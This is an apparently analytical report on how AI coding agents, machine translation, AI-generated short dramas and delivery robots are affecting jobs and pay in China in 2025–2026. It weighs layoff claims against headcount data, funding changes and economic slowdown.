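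The agent has now done the routine coding, the testing and probably the documentation, which used to fill much of a junior or mid-level programmer's week. But the change may still be wrong, even if it passes every test. The request didn't mention cancellations, for example, so the code might take the voucher away from a customer whose order the restaurant cancels on day 31. A second agent can catch many errors in review, but it cannot check the code against an unwritten rule. Someone who knows the business has to notice the gap, settle the rule with the product manager and take responsibility if customers complain.

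The table shows how this might affect a team of ten people who each work 40 hours a week. The numbers are invented.

| Hours per week | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing what to build | 80 | 80 |
| Designing the system | 40 | 40 |
| Writing routine code | 140 | 30 |
| Writing tests and documentation | 60 | 15 |
| Fixing faults | 60 | 30 |
| Reviewing code | 20 | 75 |
| Total | 400 | 270 |

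Seven people can now do the work of ten, even though the time spent reviewing has almost quadrupled. The agents might write 95% of this team's code, but the workload falls by only about a third because writing code was only part of the job. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how many programmers the company could do without.

Whether the manager dismisses three people depends on demand. If customers order 50% more software, the team has 405 hours of work a week and needs all ten people. If orders are flat, there is no work for three of them. The same agent can therefore lead to layoffs in a slump but not in a boom, so it is often wrong to treat AI and the weak economy as competing explanations for a layoff.

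Some published claims about agents are much more dramatic. IANS's *China's overworked tech force now faces mass AI-driven layoffs* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of an article in Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror, repeats the claim that 50 programmers can now match the output of 5,000, which would be a hundredfold gain. It also repeats a claim of about a fourfold gain, that one engineer can finish a month's project in a week. China has more than seven million software engineers, according to IANS's *AI disruption leaves China's software workers facing layoffs, job insecurity* (2026). If the hundredfold gain were typical, about 70,000 of them could do all the present work. The fourfold gain is believable for a small new program, but less so for a bank's payment system, where approvals and checks take up much of the time.

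However, the agents are improving quickly. In August 2026 Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies, released its Qwen3.8-Max model less than three months after the previous version. Alibaba (2026) reported that the model is better at coding and "long-horizon tasks" (jobs with many steps), and that it completes complex tasks more reliably. Alibaba also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so other companies can run it themselves. But the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and needs far more computing power than an ordinary office has, so most small software firms would have to rent access. A manager who found in the spring that an agent's mistakes took too long to correct could reasonably reach a different conclusion by the autumn.

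### The claim of 130,000 layoffs

In the summer of 2026, several outlets repeated an estimate that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Baidu had together cut about 130,000 jobs in 18 months. IANS's *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000) gives this estimate, based on the Daily Mirror. OECD's *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the cuts primarily to AI.

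Alibaba accounts for about half of the total. IANS reported that Alibaba's workforce had fallen from about 194,000 to 128,000. Those numbers match the company's published headcount, which Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (HKG:9988)* (2026) lists by quarter.

| Date | Alibaba employees |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 254,941 |
| March 2023 | 235,216 |
| March 2024 | 204,891 |
| December 2024 | 194,320 |
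| March 2025 | 124,320 |
| December 2025 | 128,197 |
| March 2026 | 131,462 |

The entire decline in Alibaba's headcount came in the first three months of 2025, when it dropped by 70,000. In that quarter Alibaba completed the sale of Sun Art, a hypermarket chain with tens of thousands of staff, and Intime, which runs department stores. Cashiers and shelf stackers left Alibaba's payroll because their shops changed owners, not because of layoffs or coding agents. Over the following year Alibaba added 7,142 people, an increase of 5.7%.

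Without Alibaba's 66,000, the estimate falls to about 64,000, and Baidu's reported cut of nearly 10,000 accounts for only a small part of that. Not all of these people were programmers. IANS reported the deepest cuts, of 30% to 50%, in travel, content and e-commerce support, none of which is a software department. It also reported that the online retailer JD.com was planning to cut about 12,000 jobs. That is about 1.3% of the 900,000 employees that Stock Analysis lists for JD.com, most of whom work in warehouses and delivery.

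Even if all 130,000 had been programmers, they would have been 1.6% of the 8.09 million people working in China's software and IT services in 2021. A loss of that size would be painful in a few districts of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen but would not by itself transform the profession.

Alibaba's headcount growth since March 2025 doesn't prove that its programmers are safe, because the company could have dismissed thousands of developers while hiring even more people for its fast-delivery business, whose revenue rose by 45% in the year to June 2026. The headcount also covers only Alibaba's own full-time employees. As Stephen G. notes, Chinese firms often get around the legal limits on layoffs by not replacing people who leave, using short contracts, and taking on workers through labour dispatch, in which an agency employs the worker and sends them to the client. The client can return dispatched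 programmers it no longer needs to the agency without changing its own headcount.

Journalists have found signs of such quiet cuts. *For China’s tech workers, AI ‘optimisation’ sounds like ‘unemployment’* (Chen, 2026) reported that technology companies "from Baidu to Xiaomi" had been trimming their teams, according to insiders and recruiters. Employees know this as *youhua*, or "optimisation", a euphemism for layoffs that is older than the AI boom. In late May, screenshots spread on Chinese social media claiming that the food delivery company Meituan would cut up to half of its product roles by the end of June. Meituan quickly denied it. The rumour is good evidence of how anxious its staff were, but not of job losses. The insiders' and recruiters' accounts are stronger evidence of cuts, though they do not establish how many programmers lost their jobs or why.

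### When AI is the product

A company can also dismiss programmers because of AI without using AI to do their work. Suppose a software firm employs 30 ordinary developers at 400,000 yuan a year each. Its owner decides to sell AI models instead, so she dismisses all 30 and hires eight specialists in training models at 1.5 million yuan each. Her wage bill is still 12 million yuan, but she employs 22 fewer people. The firm has stopped doing the developers' work, so no AI agent has taken it over.

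Developers can lose their jobs because a coding agent makes the remaining developers more productive, or because their company changes its product and their experience becomes less useful. Retraining is harder after a change of product. A Java programmer can learn to supervise an agent within weeks, but the best-paid AI vacancies require a doctorate.

Alibaba appears to be changing its business in this way, though without shrinking. In the second quarter of 2026 it combined its model laboratories, its Qwen consumer business and its office agent, QwenWork, into one division. That division's adjusted operating loss grew from 3.2 billion yuan to 13.9 billion in a year. Revenue from cloud and computing services rose by 45%, while revenue from Chinese e-commerce, excluding fast delivery, fell by 8%. Programmers who maintain shopping sites therefore work in the weaker part of the company. Alibaba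 also merged its domestic and international e-commerce groups that quarter to improve coordination. Such mergers often leave duplicate teams, whether or not AI is involved.

The cost of AI puts further pressure on staff. Alibaba's net profit fell by 75% in the quarter, to 10.4 billion yuan. Caixin's *Alibaba’s Profit Plunges as E-Commerce Business Falters, AI Investment Jumps* (2026) attributed this to a contraction in e-commerce and higher spending on AI. The company's own breakdown suggests that AI spending was the larger factor, because the adjusted operating profit of the combined e-commerce group fell by only 1%. Smaller gains on investments and a write-down of past acquisitions also contributed. This fall is at odds with the Daily Mirror's description, which IANS quoted, of layoffs that happen "even as profits grow".

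Dismissing programmers would save too little to finance an AI programme on the scale of Alibaba's. The company's quarterly capital spending, much of it on AI infrastructure, rose by 29 billion yuan from the same quarter of 2025, to 67.7 billion. If an engineer costs 1 million yuan a year, which is probably an overestimate, dismissing 10,000 of them would save 2.5 billion yuan a quarter, less than a tenth of the increase. Layoffs could still reassure investors that managers are controlling costs.

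### Slower growth in the technology sector

The technology companies' boom ended before coding agents existed. Alibaba lost about 11,000 employees between March and September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. By December 2024 its headcount was almost a quarter below the March 2022 level, and the sale of its shops had not yet taken effect. Weak consumer spending and the government's crackdown on internet companies explain most of that fall much better than AI does. In those years AI could help with code but could rarely finish a task alone.

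Wu Hong, an adviser to an institute at the Communication University of China, gave a similar explanation for job losses more generally, telling Stephen G. that broad economic pressures were straining employment more than individual advances in technology were. This was one person's judgement, and agents have improved since then. Slow growth is also a weaker explanation for cuts at Alibaba in 2026. The company's revenue rose by 10% in the third quarter, and its AI cloud revenue by 53%, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. A company growing at that rate may still cut staff in its weaker divisions, but it isn't short of work overall.

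The evidence suggests that programmers lost jobs between 2022 and 2024 mostly because their employers had stopped growing, and that by 2026 AI agents could do enough of the work to make it easier for those employers not to hire replacements.

### Programmers over 35

Chinese technology companies had a reputation for pushing out older programmers long before they had coding agents, and many job advertisements set an age limit of 35. Older employees usually earn more, are more likely to have children, and are less willing to work "996", which means 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. IANS described workers in their thirties and forties as particularly vulnerable to the layoffs of 2026, and the Daily Mirror's examples include a 45-year-old and a 35-year-old whom ByteDance had dismissed. A few examples cannot show that older programmers lost their jobs more often than others. Fei, at 40, is in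 an age group that would have been at risk even without AI.

Age discrimination and coding agents should affect different programmers. If agents take over routine code and people review it, experience becomes more valuable, because an engineer who has spent 15 years watching payment systems fail is more likely than a 24-year-old to spot a dangerous change. Employers responding only to agents should therefore keep their experienced programmers and hire fewer beginners. If a company dismisses its experienced programmers and keeps lower-paid ones in their twenties, its main motive is probably pay or age.

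The two motives can also work together. Suppose a 42-year-old programmer costs 700,000 yuan a year and a 28-year-old costs 400,000. The older one used to be worth the difference because he worked almost twice as fast, but with an AI agent both produce code at nearly the same speed. Unless his manager thinks his judgement is worth the extra 300,000 yuan, his age and salary now make him the obvious person to dismiss.

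### AI as a convenient reason

Managers may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI because replacing coders with agents sounds better to investors than losing customers. Companies that sell AI also have a reason to present their own savings as proof that their products work. Alibaba, for example, markets QwenWork as a way to raise productivity across an organisation.

After Beijing officials publicised an arbitration case in December 2025 about a worker whose job AI had taken over, many users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, described the employer as another company trying to avoid severance pay, according to Stephen G. They pointed out that most employees never take a dispute to arbitration, partly because they fear that a record of it would put off future employers. An employer that withholds severance pay will therefore usually get away with it, and if it loses in arbitration,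 it may only have to pay what it already owed.

But the same case gives employers a reason not to mention AI, because the arbitrator ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. A well-advised company will now describe its layoffs as a reorganisation, even if AI agents are doing the work. The stated reason for a layoff is therefore unreliable, since some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others replace people with AI without saying so.

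Internal records would show whether AI caused a layoff more often than public statements do. If Fei's employer had tested an agent for several months, measured how much work it completed and then cut the teams whose work it could do, AI would be the likely cause. If the company had instead cut every department by the same percentage in the week after a client left, AI would probably have been an explanation added later. Outsiders rarely see such records unless a worker brings a case.

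### Mid-level coders and beginners

Fei told Chan and Fu that the jobs of mid-level coders are "essentially replaceable in most of the cases". This appears to contradict the research on job advertisements, which found the steepest falls among beginners.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "mid-level". In many software teams, a senior engineer designs the system, mid-level programmers turn the design into working features, and beginners fix small faults while they learn. An agent is good at turning a clear design into code, so Fei is probably right that it can do much of what mid-level programmers used to do. But a programmer with eight years of experience can often move up to designing and reviewing, while a beginner usually can't.

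Job advertisements also measure recruitment, whereas Fei was talking about people who already have jobs. If a company stopped hiring graduates and dismissed some of its mid-level programmers in the same year, it would advertise fewer junior jobs, but the dismissals would not show up in its advertisements unless it later recruited replacements. Fei's claim is therefore plausible as a description of the work, but one man's experience of a layoff cannot establish that most mid-level programmers will lose their jobs. The evidence about beginners is much broader, although the weak economy may explain part of it.

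Graduate recruitment may be weaker than it looks. One Zhihu user quoted by Stephen G. wrote that their company had to hire hundreds of new graduates every year without needing them, and that most had left or lost their jobs a year later. The story is anonymous, but it fits a 2023 study in which a group of economists found that firms receiving government subsidies employed more people at first, but that the gains reversed after a year. The year's recruitment figures include young programmers hired on those terms, even if a year later they are competing with the next class of graduates and have little experience.

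State-owned companies are another source of jobs. Some regions require at least half of these companies' new hires to be recent graduates, and Helen Qiao, chief economist for Greater China at Bank of America, expects state-owned companies to soften AI's effect on young people. Like other large employers, they need programmers. But because local governments are deep in debt, these companies are unlikely to hire everyone the internet companies turn away.

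### After the layoff

Fei is taking a career break and making short videos about ordinary people's lives. He does not earn a living from them, but he hopes they will help others. If he is not looking for work, the unemployment rate does not include him. He no longer argues against the technology. He told Chan and Fu that even if it ends in disaster, people have to use it because everyone else does.

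Others try to start businesses. The enthusiasm for AI ventures that Shujing He described extends to people who have left conventional workplaces. A former programmer is well placed to start one and can plan a product, have agents write most of the code, and use other AI tools for advertising and customer service. Alibaba promises the abilities of a "one-person company" in software development, e-commerce and live streaming through its Wukong platform, according to IANS.

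Finding customers is now much harder than building the product. Suppose a programmer who used to earn 30,000 yuan a month writes a booking system for hairdressers and charges 200 yuan a month for it. She needs 150 salons to match her old salary, before she pays for the AI models, advertising and her own social insurance. She also has to take customers' calls when the system fails, including at weekends.

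Shujing He observed that almost anyone with access to AI can now do tasks that once required specialised training, especially in software and multimedia. This makes it possible for a laid-off programmer to run a one-person software business, but it also lets people without training compete with her by building simple products, such as a booking system for a relative's hair salon, over a weekend. She has a better chance if she knows something that amateurs and AI agents do not, such as how hospitals schedule operations or how exporters fill in customs forms. Many programmers at the large internet companies have had little opportunity to learn such things because they spent their careers on one small part of a large system.

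## Translators and short-drama workers

Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in the south-western city of Chengdu, has been helping to train an AI model to translate. He told Chan and Fu that this has brought him more work, at least for now, but that pay in the industry is less than half what it was years ago. Most Chinese translators work part-time, and many charge by the word or by the minute of film. A client can cut their pay by offering less for the next job, which is much easier than cutting a programmer's salary.

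Du did not give his own rates or say which year he was comparing with, but prices in Newsgd's *Finding the human voice in an age of AI translation* suggest that he is not exaggerating. Luo Qing, who works in sales at a large translation firm, said that for a recent medical project her firm quoted 800 yuan per 1,000 Chinese characters for human translation and 300 yuan, or 62.5% less, for machine translation with human editing. These are the client's prices, and the translator receives only part of them. The firm's traditional translation business had shrunk by three-quarters, while its AI-assisted work had surged.

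### From translating to correcting

Editing a machine's draft, which the industry calls post-editing, is different work from translating. Huxiu's *字幕组这次可能要彻底死透了* (2026) describes this work in a two-person volunteer group that subtitles a Japanese series for Chinese fans. About half an hour after an episode appears, several AI models have produced drafts, and the group's leader picks the best, which is 70% to 80% accurate. Wang Shan, the translator, gets up at 4.30 a.m. and spends about two hours fixing the rest, including stiff wording, pronouns that refer to the wrong person and disjointed long sentences. She also adds notes, for instance converting a character's tuition fees from yen into yuan.

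Machine drafts can also make the work harder. In larger volunteer groups, some members handed in machine translations without checking them, and the proofreaders' workload doubled. A freelancer on a fixed fee would earn less per hour if this happened.

The table shows what the change can do to a freelancer's income. The numbers are invented.

| Per month | Translating | Correcting, full workload | Correcting, fewer orders |
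|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Characters per hour | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Characters delivered | 80,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Fee per 1,000 characters (yuan) | 200 | 70 | 70 |
| Income (yuan) | 16,000 | 11,200 | 5,600 |

With a full workload, she delivers twice as much text in the same hours but earns 30% less. A fee of 100 yuan would have kept her income the same, but the client offers 70. If translators' fees at Luo's firm fell by the same percentage as the firm's prices, they would have to correct text about 2.7 times as fast as they used to translate it to earn the same.

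The last column shows what happens if her clients have no more text than before. She finishes it in half the time and has no other work. An agency with two such translators could halve each one's work or drop one, so lower fees can lead to job losses unless cheaper translation creates much more demand.

### Ms Guo and Lin Feng

The Beijing News's *国务院部署应对AI替岗* (2026) describes both steps in the case of a Ms Guo in the southern province of Guangdong. She had studied Japanese and worked for a company that exports short dramas, which are series made for phones in episodes of a minute or two. She translated and checked subtitles. At first AI produced the translation and she corrected it. Later, to save on labour costs, the company gave the checking to AI as well and cut her job.

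Guo negotiated a month to look for other work while still doing her job. The State Council's guidelines of October 2026 encourage firms to try an "unemployment buffer period" for people in her position. Her case is unusually clear evidence that AI can replace a worker, because the company still needed subtitles and software took over both of her tasks.

Lin Feng (a pseudonym) lost similar work as a freelancer. In Yicai's *AI改写出海短剧* (2026), he said he used to charge 10 to 15 yuan per minute of short drama, sometimes 20, and earned more than 10,000 yuan in his best month. In April 2026 he received his first order to translate an AI-made drama. Orders then fell rapidly, one client offered 5 yuan a minute, and the deadline for a series shrank from seven days to three. After June he had no orders. He closed his company in Shanghai, moved back to his home town and now teaches language classes.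 He also said his own translation had become much worse after he had spent a long time editing AI drafts.

Lin's rates help explain why the work stopped so suddenly. A series often runs for about 100 minutes, so his usual fee would have been 1,000 to 1,500 yuan, but only 500 at 5 yuan a minute. Wu Wanxuan, a vice president of a company that sells AI translation, told Yicai that her service costs 300 to 500 yuan a series. Lin's reduced fee was therefore close to the price of AI translation, and he could hardly go lower and still make a living. Wu also said that many clients switch to AI on a large scale after testing it on one series or even a few episodes. She expects the leading producers to keep people to check and polish the translation, but Guo's employer evidently did not think this worth the cost.

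### The industry's figures

The Translators Association of China publishes a yearly industry report, but its headline figures do not include pay rates. The table combines figures from China Daily's *China sees translation market reach 68.64b yuan in 2023*, Xinhua's *China has 6.8 million translation professionals* (2025), China Daily (2025), Newsgd and Xinhua's *更智能更专业 翻译行业迎“智变”* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
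|---|---|---|---|
| Translators (million) | 6.42 | 6.80 | 6.87 |
| Industry output (billion yuan) | 68.64 | – | 70.12 |
| Share of projects using machine translation, edited or not | – | 59.2% | Over 66% |
| Firms specialising in AI translation | – | 1,545 | 2,183 |

The number of translators has kept growing, although editing and translation had the highest AI exposure score in Peking University's index, at 0.89. But the count is a poor guide to jobs because most translators work part-time (5.47 million of 6.42 million in 2023), and those whose orders fall by half are still counted. Output per translator fell from about 10,700 yuan in 2023 to 10,200 in 2025. That is too little to live on for a year, so many of those counted must translate only occasionally.

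Translation companies have done better than Du. Operating income held steady or rose at more than 80% of them in 2024, even though clients were already using competition from AI to push for lower rates. A company can maintain its income by handling more text and paying translators less per page. According to the association's 2026 report, AI is replacing junior posts, while experienced translators who can handle difficult content are becoming scarcer.

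Translators' pay was already falling before the AI Plus programme of 2025, though the government's campaign may have sped up the decline. Newsgd dates the turning point to 2016, when Google's neural translation system greatly reduced errors. By 2024, 97.7% of practitioners used translation technology.

### Fewer language degrees

Universities have been cutting language degrees for even longer. Between 2018 and 2022, 109 universities dropped foreign-language majors, including 26 that dropped Japanese, 21 English and 10 Korean (Zou, 2025, *English majors face uncertain future as AI replaces basic skills*). OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that period, so generative AI cannot have caused these closures, though older translation software may have contributed.

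The University of Science and Technology of China, one of the country's best, dropped its English major in 2023. In 2025 Beijing Language and Culture University stopped admitting students to seven master's courses in translation, and East China Normal University did the same for its undergraduate degrees in translation and German, according to the ifeng commentary *这是今年跌得最惨的专业* (2026).

Other universities have merged or renamed their language schools. Yicai's *多所高校宣布调整外语学院* (2026) reported that Wuhan Textile University combined its schools of foreign languages and media in late 2026, and that the University of Emergency Management renamed its language school and now teaches languages together with emergency work and technology. The universities say they want graduates who combine a language with another skill. Ding Changfa, an economist at Xiamen University, told Yicai that AI had affected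 language degrees more than most.

Universities also offered too many of these degrees. The number of universities offering them rose from 200 to more than 600 between 1999 and 2010, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese foreign language majors face uncertain future as AI replaces basic skills*. In 2023 only about a third of translation students chose to work in a related industry. The government has been redirecting universities towards technology. Between 2021 and 2025 universities opened 10,200 undergraduate programmes of all kinds and closed or suspended 12,200, with foreign languages among the main targets, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese universities cut 30% of degrees in AI-focused overhaul*. Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Speaks With Rest of World About Chinese Universities* (2026) attributes the cuts to both state planning and AI translation.

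Few universities had closed their undergraduate translation degrees by early 2025. 杭州师范大学 (2025) published a ranking of the majors that universities had closed most often since 2021, and translation came 100th, with apparently 12 closures. In 2023, 309 universities offered the degree. But suspensions may not count as closures, and a university that stops admitting students can keep the degree on its books for years.

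### What fell by 75%

A Peking University team led by Zhang Dandan estimated in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (2026) that the short-drama industry supported 690,000 jobs directly and 1.34 million indirectly in 2025. The direct work came to 36.85 million days, or about 53 days per person. That is enough work for roughly 150,000 full-time jobs. The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry* therefore exaggerates in describing more than two million people as depending on these dramas for a living.

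Chan and Fu, citing Chinese media, reported that the number of live-action short series fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. KOCPC, a Taiwanese website, reports the same percentage fall for that quarter, but only in short dramas starting production at Hengdian, China's largest film studio complex. The national claim probably came from this local one. Film crews shot 4,016 short dramas at Hengdian in 2025, according to 新民周刊 (2026), or about 1,000 in an average quarter, so a 75% fall would mean about 750 fewer shoots.

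The number of live-action series released across the country probably fell by much less. *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the China Netcasting Services Association counted about 128,000 new short dramas in the first quarter and found that more than 95% were AI-generated. That leaves about 6,000 live-action series. An AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026) describes the 128,000 as nearly four times the total for the previous year, which implies an average of a little over 8,000 a quarter in 2025. Even if all of those had been live-action, the number would have fallen by only about a quarter.

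However, releases lag behind filming, and crews had shot many of the winter's new series before the slump. Filming may have fallen by around 75% outside Hengdian too. An executive in Xi'an, another centre of the industry, estimates that monthly live-action production fell by 70% to 80%, according to Caixin's summary.

The number of new AI-made series grew far faster than live-action filming shrank. KOCPC counted 655 in August 2025 and 74,313 in August 2026, more than a hundred times as many. But according to Caixin's summary, a live-action series takes a crew of nearly 40 people three to five days, not counting preparation, while an AI team has fewer than ten people. If a live-action series employs 40 people for five days and an AI series employs five people for the same time, it takes eight AI series to provide as much work as one live-action series, and the AI series provide no work for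 actors.

### Actors, crews and writers

Luo Haoyu, an actor in Zhengzhou, used to work on set up to 28 days a month. In the three months after the Spring Festival in February 2026, he worked 20 days, and his monthly income fell from around 20,000 yuan to about 5,000, he told Sixth Tone (*China's Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*). Xu Peng had made almost ten short dramas since July 2025 and expected to return to Hengdian after the holiday. Instead, the production company laid off staff, cancelled most of its live-action projects and turned several scripts into AI productions, Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊) reported. Xu has been selling vegetables at markets near his home town.

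Film crews can lose income even when they keep their jobs. Li Jun, a director at the Zhengzhou company Zhoutu Culture, now shoots a series in three days, down from seven or eight in 2025. Her core crew still has about 30 people, but those paid by the day earn less than half as much per series. About ten stunt and effects workers have lost their places because the company has cut their scenes or now makes them with AI. For one scene, the crew filmed an actor lying face down on a table in front of a small green screen, then used AI to make him appear to fall from the sky.

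Zhoutu's full-time staff fell from more than 500 in 2025 to around 200, while its output fell from as many as 200 dramas a month to about 30. It offered many of its directors work on AI series at about 30% less pay. Li refused, but eight of the ten or so directors she knew who faced this choice accepted. Wang Benzhi, a production manager, lost a new job before he started it, when his employer switched entirely to AI, according to Ma (2026), *China’s Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI*.

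There is less evidence on writers, and most of it concerns changes in how they work. A scriptwriter at a leading company told Yicai that she usually has AI write a first draft and then revises it, while the cheapest scripts come straight from the software. In extreme cases, a writer has a day or two to finish a script. Wang Zhicheng, who wrote educational videos for children rather than short dramas, told Chan and Fu that his company's owner had laid off about half of its 13 scriptwriters. Wang then resigned and now makes picture books. He found AI scripts repetitive and formulaic, but this may matter less to producers of short dramas, whose plots already follow formulas.

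### AI or the loss of funding

In February 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, a model that could generate convincing video for about 1 yuan a second. Later that month, its short-drama platform, Hongguo, began to withdraw the guaranteed funding that had paid for many live-action series. According to Caixin's summary, Hongguo had offered 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per series in 2025, often more than the series cost to make. Hongguo then concluded in an internal review that the incentives were too broad, and set itself higher profit targets. It might therefore have cut funding even without a better video model, though cheap AI series made the decision much easier.

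A fall in demand does not explain the slump well. Short dramas had 851 million users in China by May 2026, and if audiences had tired of the format, AI series would have suffered too. New regulation is also a poor explanation, because stricter licensing would probably have delayed AI and live-action series alike, and officials supported both in 2026. Shanghai announced computing and data support for AI dramas, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026), and regulators funded higher-quality productions in 11 provinces. Regulation matters more for the volunteer subtitle groups, several of which closed in 2025 under pressure from copyright enforcement as well as AI.

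Researchers could separate the effects of AI from those of lost funding by comparing producers who had relied on Hongguo's guarantees with those who never received them. If both groups stopped filming at the same rate, AI would be the likelier cause. They could also compare types of story, because losing a guarantee hurts a family drama as much as a fantasy, but AI saves far more money on the fantasy. Zhoutu's founder, Wang Huan, has moved towards cheap rural dramas because AI is better at "two immortals arguing in the sky" than at people quarrelling outside a village house. His choice suggests that AI has changed what is worth filming. Xu's case is more direct evidence of AI's effect, because the company went ahead with several of the same scripts without actors.

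But funding clearly mattered too. In May ByteDance pledged 1.5 billion yuan for live-action series, and six large platforms announced investments totaling at least 6 billion yuan. Live-action output recovered in the second quarter, and the AI share of new releases fell from over 95% to 64%. Some of the recovery came from shelved projects, and much of the promised money is very unlikely to have reached finished series by June, so it is too early to tell how many of the lost shoots will return.

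Live-action filming for the export market also shrank outside China, where Hongguo's guarantees are a less likely cause. A producer in the United States told DoNews for *“你被AI取代了”* (2026) that after the second quarter, overseas shoots were down at least 30% to 50% from a year earlier. Blake Manning, an actor there, received an offer for a short drama in April and then learned by message that AI had replaced her.

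## Delivery workers

Many people in China already see driverless vans on their streets, but there is less evidence of harm to delivery workers than to translators or film crews. Chan and Fu's statement that food delivery robots were "potentially threatening the livelihoods of millions" of riders is a forecast. They interviewed no delivery workers and found that humanoid robots sort parcels only on a small scale. Radio Free Asia's *连快递员都不安全了？* (2026) also describes fears, which grew after JD.com's founder, Liu Qiangdong, said that robots could eventually do the work of couriers and food riders.

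There seems to be no record of a courier or rider losing a job or pay to a machine, and no individual case as clear as Ms Guo's in translation. Some losses may have gone unrecorded, because a rider who receives fewer orders has no dismissal letter to show a journalist or a court. But losses so far are probably small, given the number of machines in use and the work they do.

### Which machine does which part

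A parcel usually goes from a sorting centre to a local depot, then a shorter distance to a neighbourhood parcel station or a courier's delivery area, and finally to the customer's door, and no single machine handles every stage.

Sorting is the most automated stage. JD.com's logistics arm uses its "Wolf Pack" robots for warehousing, sorting and transport in more than 20 Chinese provinces, according to TechNode's *JD Logistics unveils five year plan to deploy millions of robots* (2025). iResearch's industry white paper *2025年中国无人城配车行业白皮书* (2026) breaks down the costs of YTO Express, a large parcel company, by stage. Automated sorting and larger lorries helped cut YTO's cost per parcel from 3.28 yuan in 2016 to 2.09 yuan in 2024. The cost of final delivery fell only from 1.30 yuan to 1.27 yuan, so its share of the total rose from 40% to 61%. Delivery companies therefore have a strong reason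 to automate it next.

Driverless vans cover the short road trips. They are box-shaped, have no cab and usually travel at 40 kilometres an hour or less. In Yueyang, in the central province of Hunan, a van takes about ten minutes to drive from a courier company's outlet to a community parcel station, according to People's Daily's *Over 6,000 autonomous delivery vehicles in operation across China* (2025). In Shenzhen, the courier Du Linzhong collects parcels that a van brings to a fixed stop and takes them to homes and offices, according to 时代财经's *APEC深圳打工人图鉴* (2026).

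Smaller robots work mainly on campuses, in buildings and on other closed sites. Some in Shenzhen ride the metro to restock a convenience shop in a station. Smaller robots could replace riders more directly than vans can, because they can use lifts and get close to the customer.

Delivery drones fly between fixed points. In Shenzhen's Talent Park, a Meituan drone lands on top of a cabinet, a mechanical arm puts the meal in a locker, and the customer walks over to collect it. Drones suit the park because riders cannot cycle in parts of it and used to struggle to find customers who were walking around. The cabinet handles more than 300 orders a day, which is the work of about ten riders if each delivers 30. All cargo drones in the city made more than a million flights in 2025, or about 2,700 a day. If every flight carried one meal, they would do the work of roughly 90 riders at the same rate.

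### Fleets and permits

China had more than 55,000 driverless delivery vans in the first half of 2026, almost twice as many as a year earlier, according to a China Federation of Logistics and Purchasing survey cited in 中金在线's *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (2026). People's Daily put the number in large-scale commercial use at just over 6,000 at the end of 2024. iResearch's figure for 2025 is only about 30,000, so the counts may use different definitions, but they all show very fast growth.

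JD Logistics said in October 2025 that it would buy 3 million robots, 1 million driverless vehicles and 100,000 drones within five years. iResearch expects China to have more than 3.5 million driverless vans by 2030, nearly one for each of the country's roughly 4.3 million couriers. To reach that number, the fleet would have to grow more than sixtyfold from its 2026 size, and iResearch calls the assumption behind its own sales forecast optimistic.

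Operators also need each city's permission to use its roads. Beijing issued the first codes for such vehicles in 2021, to Meituan, JD.com and the van maker Neolix. By June 2025, 103 cities had opened roads to trials. On 26 March 2026, Shenzhen became the first city to let the vans run at night, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The number of night routes there rose from two to 708 by October.

Many of Shenzhen's permitted van routes must have stood idle on many nights in October. The city's vans drove 125,000 kilometres at night that month, or less than six kilometres per route per night, while the trip that 时代财经 describes, from a warehouse to a JD.com depot, is eight kilometres one way.

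Driverless vans face other delays on country roads. Sun Shuaijun, who supplies the vans in Juye, a county in the eastern province of Shandong, told 齐鲁晚报 for *不光能送快递，县乡干洗店、回收站都用上了无人配送车* (2026) that technicians have to map a route again and file it with the authorities whenever a customer adds a stop or a village rebuilds its road. He said this was slow and expensive. Local officials could also use the permits to slow automation if they take seriously the State Council's call in October for caution over AI in labour-intensive industries, because a city can withhold approval for a van's route far more easily than it can stop a translation agency from using a language model.

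### What a van saves

iResearch compared the monthly cost of a driverless van with that of an electric van and its driver. It spread the purchase price of each vehicle over five years.

| Yuan per month | Van with driver | Driverless van |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1,333 | 2,083 |
| Driver's pay | 6,000 | – |
| Electricity | 600 | 500 |
| Insurance and maintenance | 300 | – |
| Total | 8,233 | 2,583 |

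The driverless van costs 69% less, almost entirely because it has no driver to pay. The entry for insurance and maintenance may be blank because the price of the van covers both. 齐鲁晚报 found that shopkeepers in Juye pay about 2,600 yuan a month for a Neolix van on a four-year instalment plan that includes repairs and insurance. Customers also pay less. In a sample of orders on the ride-hailing company Didi's freight service in Qingdao in March 2026, a driverless van cost 31 yuan and an ordinary small van 93 yuan. These prices may be promotional because the service is new, and neither comparison includes pay for the people who load the vans.

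The saving looks smaller per parcel. One Neolix model can move almost 2,000 parcels a day. At 2,000 a day for 30 days, the driverless van costs about 4 fen (hundredths of a yuan) per parcel and the van with a driver about 14 fen. The difference, about 9 fen when calculated from unrounded costs, is only about 7% of the 1.27 yuan per parcel that YTO spent on final delivery, most of which pays for work the van does not do.

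The van could save much more by changing the courier's day. iResearch estimates that couriers spend 20% of their time at the depot, 40% on the way to customers, 10% on the way back and 30% at the customer's end. It expects vans to let couriers spend all their time at the customer's end, and presents this as freeing them to give better service. But if couriers did spend all their time there, three could deliver as many parcels as ten do now.

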